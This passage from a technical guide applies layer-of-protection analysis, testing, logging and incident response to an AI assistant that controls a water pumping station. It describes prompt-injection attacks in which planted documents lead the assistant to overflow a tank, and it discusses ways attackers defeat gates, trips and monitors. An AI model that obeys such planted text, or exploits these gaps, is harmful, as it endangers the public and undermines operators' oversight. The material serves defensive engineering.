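The PFD depends on how often staff test the device. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and staff test and repair a single device every *T* years, its average PFD is approximately

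λ*T* ÷ 2.

A float switch with a 2% annual rate of hidden faults and a yearly test has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. If staff test it only every two years, the PFD doubles.

People can also be part of a protective function. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a plant to claim that an alarm and the operator's response to it reduce risk by up to a factor of ten. To claim a larger reduction, the plant has to treat the whole chain, from sensor to operator to valve, as a safety instrumented system.

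A tenfold reduction would mean that operators approve no more than one harmful request in ten. With the best display in the office study, reviewers approved 24.2% of harmful requests, about a fourfold reduction. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4%, a reduction by a factor of only 1.2. Neither group was responding to plant alarms, so the comparison is rough, but the utility should not assume a tenfold reduction without testing its own operators.

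### A layer of protection analysis for the pump

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) combines these probabilities to estimate how often an accident will happen. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, describe the usual steps:

1. Choose one accident scenario and set a tolerable frequency for it.
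2. Estimate how often its initiating event occurs.
3. List the protection layers that are independent of one another, and give each a PFD.
4. Multiply the frequency by all the PFDs.
5. Add protection or reduce the initiating event if the result exceeds the target.

If the initiating event happens *f*₀ times a year and the layers have PFDs *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, the accident frequency is

*f* = *f*₀ × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × …

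Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders send the assistant 100 hostile documents a year and it obeys 1% of them. Assume also that each success produces a command that would overflow the tank. The initiating event then happens 100 × 0.01 = 1 time a year. The command gate misses 1 such command in 10, and the high-level trip fails 1 time in 100. The result is

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overflows a year,

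or one every 1,000 years on average. If the utility's target is 0.0001, the risk is ten times too high. It could consider several changes.

| Change | Overflows a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| Add an approver who misses 86% of harmful requests | 0.00086 |
| Add an approver who misses 24% | 0.00024 |
| Add an approver who misses 10% | 0.0001 |
| Reduce hostile documents from 100 a year to 10, for example by not reading the inbox | 0.0001 |
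| Add a second independent trip that fails 1 time in 10 | 0.0001 |

An inattentive approver barely changes the result, while the assistant could meet the target by reading less. The calculation is useful for comparing such options. But King (2015), a reliability specialist at ABB Consulting, warns in *LOPA* that the method's simplicity can create a false sense of security when analysts have not properly understood the whole scenario.

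*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from the regulator HSE, examined these calculations after the 2005 Buncefield disaster, in which an overfilled fuel tank led to a huge explosion. The board that investigated the disaster recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling.

### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying the PFDs is correct only if the failure of one layer does not make the failure of another more likely. In general, the chance that both the gate and the trip fail is

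P(gate fails) × P(trip fails, given that the gate has failed).

If the gate and the trip use the same level sensor, the second probability may be much higher than 0.01. Suppose the shared sensor reads too low in 1% of cases, so the gate releases the command and the trip does not act, and suppose their other faults remain independent. The chance that both fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. The tank would overflow about 0.011 times a year, which is 11 times the original estimate and 110 times the target.

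If the approval gate and the safety trip share a network, one intruder might disable both. Lamar University's *rethinking industrial resiliency*, on petrochemical plants in Texas, warns that shared power, networks and engineering computers can silently undermine the assumption that these systems are independent. A trip with its own sensor, power supply and wiring avoids most of these connections.

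Anthropic's experiment is a real example of overlapping layers. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers would have refused about 16 of those 116 if their decisions had been independent of the classifier's, but they refused only 6. The commands that the classifier missed apparently tended to look harmless to people too, so human review was least useful for those commands.

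An attacker can also choose when to attack. Suppose the trip is unavailable 1% of the time, entirely because maintenance takes it out of service for about 88 hours a year. A wrong command at a random time has a 1% chance of falling in that period, but a contractor who knows the schedule can time an attack for it. If every hostile document took effect during maintenance, the trip would provide no protection and the tank would overflow 0.1 times a year, 1,000 times the target. Lamar University's work raises the same concern about storms, when operators can see and control less of the plant.

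The utility can easily remove this risk by suspending the assistant's write access whenever the trip is out of service. The other numbers are harder to correct. The gate's 1 in 10 figure is an average over many commands, and an attacker who understands the gate can pick one that it misses. The 1% figure for obeyed documents may also be too low for an attacker who practises on another copy of the model.

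### Can such an analysis cover deliberate attacks?

Some critics argue that these problems make the whole method unsuitable for analyzing attacks. Langner (2017) notes that safety analysts used to exclude combinations of failures because nobody had observed them, whereas an attacker would logically manipulate several components at once. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, makes a similar point about nuclear plants. It accepts that engineers can model an attack's consequences, but calls estimates of its likelihood "controversial at best".

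Wright and colleagues reviewed six methods of hazard analysis, including layers of protection analysis (LOPA), and found that all of them assume safety controls will stay effective and unaltered. Engineers can estimate a safety system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) from records of equipment failure. A similar estimate for attacks is harder to support because attackers change their methods and there are few data on how often they succeed.

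One response is to estimate likelihood differently. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, suggests combining a system's vulnerabilities with the chance that an attacker has the skill, resources and motive to exploit them. Wright and colleagues also describe a proposed extension, CLOPA, which adds security failures to the usual calculation. If the pump's trip has a 1% chance of breaking down and, independently, a 5% chance that an intruder has disabled it, its total chance of failure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%, but the 5% is still a guess.

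The other reply is to leave out the likelihood of an attack. In the method ISA describes, an analyst asks whether an attacker could cause the initiating event and defeat every safeguard. If at least one safeguard is beyond the attacker's reach, the analyst moves on to the next scenario. Otherwise, the severity of the consequence determines how much security the plant needs. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, IEC 61511 now requires a security risk assessment of safety instrumented systems, and the assessment can include a search for such scenarios.

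This avoids guessing what attackers will do, but a safeguard that nobody can hack may still break. The utility can account for both attacks and ordinary failures by giving no credit to any safeguard an attacker could reach and applying PFDs only to the rest. At the pumping station, that removes the gate and the operator from the calculation. With one wrong command a year and a hardwired float switch that fails 1 time in 100, the tank would overflow 0.01 times a year, which is 100 times the target.

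Wright and colleagues recommend a mix of safeguards, including physical ones. For the tank, the utility could add an overflow pipe that carries excess water to a drain. If the pipe is blocked 1 time in 100, the frequency of harmful overflows falls to 0.0001 a year, which meets the target. This figure assumes that the switch and the pipe fail independently, but a utility that neglects to test the switch may also neglect to clear the pipe.

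## Testing, monitoring and recovering

The overflow estimates for the pumping station depend on assumed numbers, such as the assistant obeying 1% of hostile documents. Tests can replace some of these assumptions with measurements, but the utility cannot run the tests on a pump that supplies a town.

### From simulated devices to the live plant

CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to start on test equipment, where crude simulations let engineers try many versions quickly. More realistic systems come next, including hardware-in-the-loop setups, which connect a real controller to a simulated process. The AI system should go into the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. For the pumping station, this could mean testing in four stages.

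| Stage | What the utility connects | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated devices | The assistant, with software imitations of the PLC and tank | Wrong tools, wrong values and obedience to planted text, over thousands of runs | Quirks of the real PLC |
| Hardware in the loop | A real PLC of the same model, controlling a simulated tank | Delays, rejected values and behaviour after a restart | Mistakes in the station's own settings |
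| Non-production copy | The station's SCADA project, accounts, gate and firewall rules, on separate equipment | A permission that is too broad, or a tag name that points to the wrong pump | Documents and conditions that nobody thought to copy |
| Read-only use in the live plant | Live readings and real documents, with no route for writing | Proposals that an experienced operator would reject | The effects of commands, and most attacks |

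The copy in the third stage also needs protection, because a SCADA project would help someone plan an attack. The agencies warn against exposing production data in test environments.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a rig that could be used for this kind of non-production testing. GPT-4o received live temperatures, pressures and flows from the rig over OPC UA, along with a digital twin's predictions, and advised on taking the rig from idle to power generation. Its prompt included the operating limits, such as 80°C for the coolant loops. The case study examined the quality of the advice during one start-up, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to an attacker.

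A separate read-only stage is easy to add, though the agencies do not prescribe one. Software records each speed the assistant would have set, and an operator compares it with what the staff did. If the assistant proposes four changes a day, collecting 300 proposals takes 75 days. Few, if any, of those proposals would involve a hostile document, so this stage mainly measures ordinary mistakes. Testers should not plant their own instructions in the live work-order database to speed up testing, because a contractor or another program might act on them.

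### IndustriConnect and its mock devices

In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) offer a ready-made version of the first stage. They built MCP servers, which they call adapters, for ten industrial protocols and paired each with a mock device. They tested the adapters for Modbus, OPC UA and MQTT, a messaging protocol that many sensors use. The mock Modbus device updates once a second and imitates simple physical links, so switching on its pump changes the pressure and flow. An engineer can later point the same adapter at real equipment without changing the tools the assistant uses.

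| Tests | Runs | What they covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 480 | Reading, writing and refusing writes | All succeeded |
| Faults | 210 | Wrong addresses, wrong data types and values out of range | The adapters returned a usable error every time |
| Stress | 120 | Overlapping requests, rapid reads and restarts | The MQTT restart task failed every time |
| Recovery | 60 | Reconnecting after a device restarts | All three adapters reconnected |

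The MQTT adapter failed the stress test because its software did not reconnect within the one second allowed. It recovered when allowed three seconds. An assistant that requests the tank level during such a gap would get an error, and the utility should test whether the assistant then waits or guesses the level.

A setting on each server disables writes. In 30 runs with writes disabled, the Modbus adapter refused every write. Xavier and colleagues describe this setting as a configuration control, not a form of authentication, so anyone who can edit it can turn writes back on. The adapter also rejects values outside a Modbus register's range of 0 to 65,535, and it rejected 70,000. A pump speed of 800% would fit within that range, so the utility would still need a command gate with limits based on its own tank.

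In these runs, the researchers used fixed sequences of tool calls instead of a language model, so they could test the adapters without the variation a model introduces. The results are good evidence that the connection works, but they provide no evidence about prompt injection, which the researchers list as an open risk. They recommend that anyone using the adapters in production first set up separate permissions for each tool, a log of every write, and human approval for safety-critical writes.

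### The Department of Energy's testbeds

A utility that cannot build its own test system may be able to use a government one. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced a testbed called Mjölnir in April. Energy companies can upload an AI model and run attacks on it to see how likely it is to behave unsafely or reveal confidential data.

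Mjölnir tests models, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, its tools and the equipment around it. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced an extension called Stormbreaker, for language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. It supports two kinds of experiment:

- In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the prompt or a tool, and measure the effect.
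- In limit discovery, they make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

For the pumping station, a configuration test might change only the prompt and keep the model, documents and tank the same. A limit test might keep adding alarms, older readings and conflicting reports until the assistant chose a harmful speed.

The department invites utilities and other organisations to ask for demonstrations or collaboration. It published no test results with the announcement, so a supplier's claim to have used Stormbreaker would mean little unless the supplier also gave the scenarios and scores.

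### What a test should count

A test should count both the unsafe commands the gate releases and the safe ones it blocks, as Xia did. Xia also reported separately on requests that would push the voltage well past the limit. A test at the pumping station could likewise separate commands that would fill the tank slightly past its 480-cubic-metre limit from those that would flood the street.

The utility should count both the unsafe commands the assistant proposes and the unsafe commands the gate releases. For example, it could compare these counts on the same tests before and after a model upgrade.

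| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile documents in the test | 300 | 300 |
| Unsafe commands proposed | 6 | 60 |
| Unsafe commands released | 0 | 1 |
| Safe commands proposed in ordinary conditions | 300 | 300 |
| Safe commands blocked | 9 | 9 |

The tenfold rise in unsafe proposals could not be due to chance, and it shows that the station now depends much more on its gate. The difference between one release and none could easily be chance.

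Someone also has to decide which commands were unsafe, and the assistant's own account is a poor basis for that. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a set of tests for agents that study power grids, gives an agent credit only if its claims pass engineering checks that it cannot see. At the pumping station, the test software could record the true level in the simulated tank. The assistant and the gate would see only the sensor readings, which the testers could falsify.

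The utility should repeat the tests after every change to the model, the prompt or a tool, because a defence that works with one model may fail with another, as happened in the simulated nuclear control room. It should also retest when it adds new pumps or the agent starts reading new kinds of document. If a cloud company hosts the model, the contract should fix the model version and require notice before an upgrade, so that the utility knows when to retest.

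### How many clean trials support a claim

If an agent fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it is smaller still if *p* is higher. After 300 trials without a failure, testers therefore say that the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence.

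To find the upper limit for any clean run, set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, the shortcut used earlier for the incident record.

| Independent trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and a tester who allows for one failure needs 473 trials to support the 1% claim. The utility should choose the number of trials beforehand, because a tester who keeps testing until the results look good can make almost any agent seem safe.

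Repeating the same text adds much less information than trying a new one. If the 300 trials consist of ten texts sent 30 times each, and each text either always works or never does, the test contains only ten independent trials and its upper limit is 26%, not 1%. The 30 refused writes in *IndustriConnect* are similar, since fixed software normally responds the same way to the same input.

The same problem arises when a developer repairs a failure. If two of the 300 texts mislead the assistant, the developer can reword the prompt until neither does. A clean second run with the same texts shows only that the repair worked on them, because the developer fitted the prompt to those texts. Supporting the 1% claim again would take 300 new texts.

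Even a run with no successful attacks covers only attacks like the ones tested. The 1% limit is also not especially low, since with 100 hostile documents a year it allows one success a year, the figure the layer of protection analysis started from. A limit of 0.1% needs 3,000 trials, which would take 50 hours on simulated devices at one minute each. At an hour each on a physical rig, they would take about four months, so most attack tests belong in the first stage.

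### Identity, logs and alerts

Testing ends when the utility decides to connect the assistant, but an attacker can keep trying for years. The utility therefore needs to be able to tell what the assistant did, what it had read and whether its behaviour has changed.

Giving the assistant a separate identity lets staff distinguish its commands from an operator's. Some software makes this difficult, such as the *IndustriConnect* adapters, which run every request with the same privileges and keep no audit log. If two assistants shared an adapter, staff could not use its records to tell them apart. Even a good identity system doesn't show why the assistant acted. It also doesn't show which commands an operator entered on the assistant's advice, unless the operator records that.

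To connect a command with its possible cause, the utility has to log the assistant's inputs as well as its outputs. CISA recommends keeping both, with timestamps. For a change of pump speed, a useful record would contain:

- the assistant's identity, and the versions of its model, prompt and tools;
- the full text of everything it had read in the session, with the source of each item;
- every tool call and reply, in order;
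- the gate's decision, and the readings that the gate used;
- the speed that the PLC reported afterwards.

The software that fetched the text should supply the source labels, not the assistant. Xia's test system attached such labels to every tool's output so that a reviewer could compare the agent's report with the gate's evidence.

The record shows what the assistant read before it acted, but not which item caused the action. An investigator can test whether a suspicious document was the cause by replaying the session on simulated devices with and without it. Each version needs many runs because a language model may answer differently each time. If the pump speeds up in 18 of 20 runs with the document and in none without it, the document is very probably the cause.

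The assistant should not be able to edit the logs. It should also be unable to read them during ordinary work, because they contain any planted text it has received. An investigator who asks another AI tool to summarise the logs exposes that tool to the same text.

Alerts can reveal unusual writes while there is still time to act. One of CISA's examples uses statistical process control, which flags values far outside normal variation. If the assistant makes an average of four independent changes a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √4 = 2. An alert set three standard deviations above the average would sound when the assistant makes more than ten changes in a day. The utility could also set alerts for any command the gate refuses and any write soon after the assistant reads a new outside document.

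These alerts would catch a burst of commands but could miss a single command that changes a speed to another value within its normal range. More sensitive alerts would produce more false alarms.

Current detection is also slow compared with how quickly a tank can overflow. According to Zorz, respondents to the 2026 SANS survey of industrial security staff found 41% of incidents within 24 hours. The tank in the earlier example overflows in two hours with the pump at full speed. Hinton (2026) adds in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that dedicated monitoring tools found 38% of incidents and human operators noticed 20%. An operator who thinks the pump is behaving oddly should therefore have someone to call, even when no alert has sounded.

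### Responding to a suspected hijack

Suppose an alert at 2 a.m. shows that the assistant has raised the pump to 88% soon after reading a contractor's work order. At the usual demand, the 400-cubic-metre tank will overflow in about three hours. Nobody knows yet whether this is an attack, a false reading or a mistake, but the first steps are the same in each case.

1. Remove the assistant's write access. The operator disables its account at the gate and blocks its connection at the firewall. Asking the assistant to stop is not enough, because it may still be following the planted text. The operator also cancels its standing approvals and waiting commands, and suspends its access to email and work orders.
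2. Return the pump to conventional control. The PLC will hold 88% after the assistant has gone, so the operator has to enter a safe speed or switch on the ordinary control loop. Before choosing a speed, the operator compares the main level reading with the second sensor. If the tank is nearly full, this step comes first.
3. Check the settings against a known good copy. An engineer reads the setpoints, alarm thresholds and control program from the equipment and compares them with a copy that the assistant could never alter. The copy has to date from before the assistant read the first suspicious document, which may be weeks before the alert. For each difference, the engineer asks the person who made the change to confirm it. A matching work order is not enough, because a forged one may have caused the problem.
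4. Preserve the logs. Staff copy the assistant's session records, the gate's decisions, the historian data and the SCADA and firewall logs, along with the original documents. If a cloud company hosts the model, they ask it to keep its records too. Someone should start on this as soon as the pump is safe, since many systems overwrite old logs.
5. Clear the assistant's stored memory and documents. Staff isolate the suspicious work order, then remove it from the search index and from any notes or summaries based on it. They also check work orders that the assistant wrote and other agents that read the same text. Clearing comes last because the memory is evidence.

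The control-program check matters even if the assistant could change only the pump's speed, because an intruder might have used the assistant as a distraction, or the assistant's permissions might have been broader than anyone realised. If the engineer finds a changed program, staff can reload a backup, as they did at the smaller Polish heat and power plant.

CISA advises owners to cover AI failures and attacks in their incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. Its guidance gives no procedure for clearing an agent's memory, so the utility should ask the supplier before an incident where the assistant stores text and how to delete it. If the supplier cannot say, it is safer to build a new assistant from trusted files.

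The utility should not restore write access just because the pump is running normally. The investigators first add the document and variations on it to the test collection and repeat the tests. The assistant can then return in read-only mode. Disconnecting the assistant over a false alert deprives the utility of its help for only a few days, so operators should be free to do so on suspicion alone.

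### Running without the assistant

The response becomes much harder if investigators suspect that the attacker also reached the SCADA server. Staff may then have to disconnect it and run the stations by hand.

Zorz reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners in a SANS Institute survey said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they could do so partially, and 40% did not know. Jason Christopher presented the survey on 10 November in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026).

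The survey asked about losing central control altogether, so the 15% does not measure how many plants could cope without an AI agent. A plant that loses only an assistant still has working PLC loops and SCADA screens. The answers are also opinions, and Hinton notes that the survey's sponsors were seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools. The large share of respondents who did not know may be the more useful result, because a plant can find out by testing.

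A staffing example shows why the answer is often uncertain. Suppose the SCADA server and the automatic loops are both unavailable at the utility's 20 stations, each station needs a visit every five hours, and a visit takes an hour with travel. One person can cover five stations, so the utility needs four people on duty at all times, or 24 eight-hour shifts over 48 hours. A utility with one person on call would need outside help. If the local PLC loops still work, however, the stations may need only occasional checks.

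Staff experience is another limit, especially where people have come to rely on an assistant. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

Regular practice would help staff keep their manual skills. According to Hinton, 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Among those that test yearly and include control systems in their recovery plans, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These recovery times are expected, not measured, and better-funded organisations may both test more and recover faster.

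The SANS Institute recommends that operations staff and engineers rehearse realistic scenarios with security teams. Security leaders told SANS that only 58% of exercise programmes require plant managers and frontline operators to attend. The pumping station could start with a small drill in which a manager disconnects the assistant on a quiet weekday without warning the shift. The operators then run the station for a day while an engineer compares the settings with the known good copy. If the comparison takes until evening, the copy is out of date or too hard to use, and the utility can fix it before a real incident.
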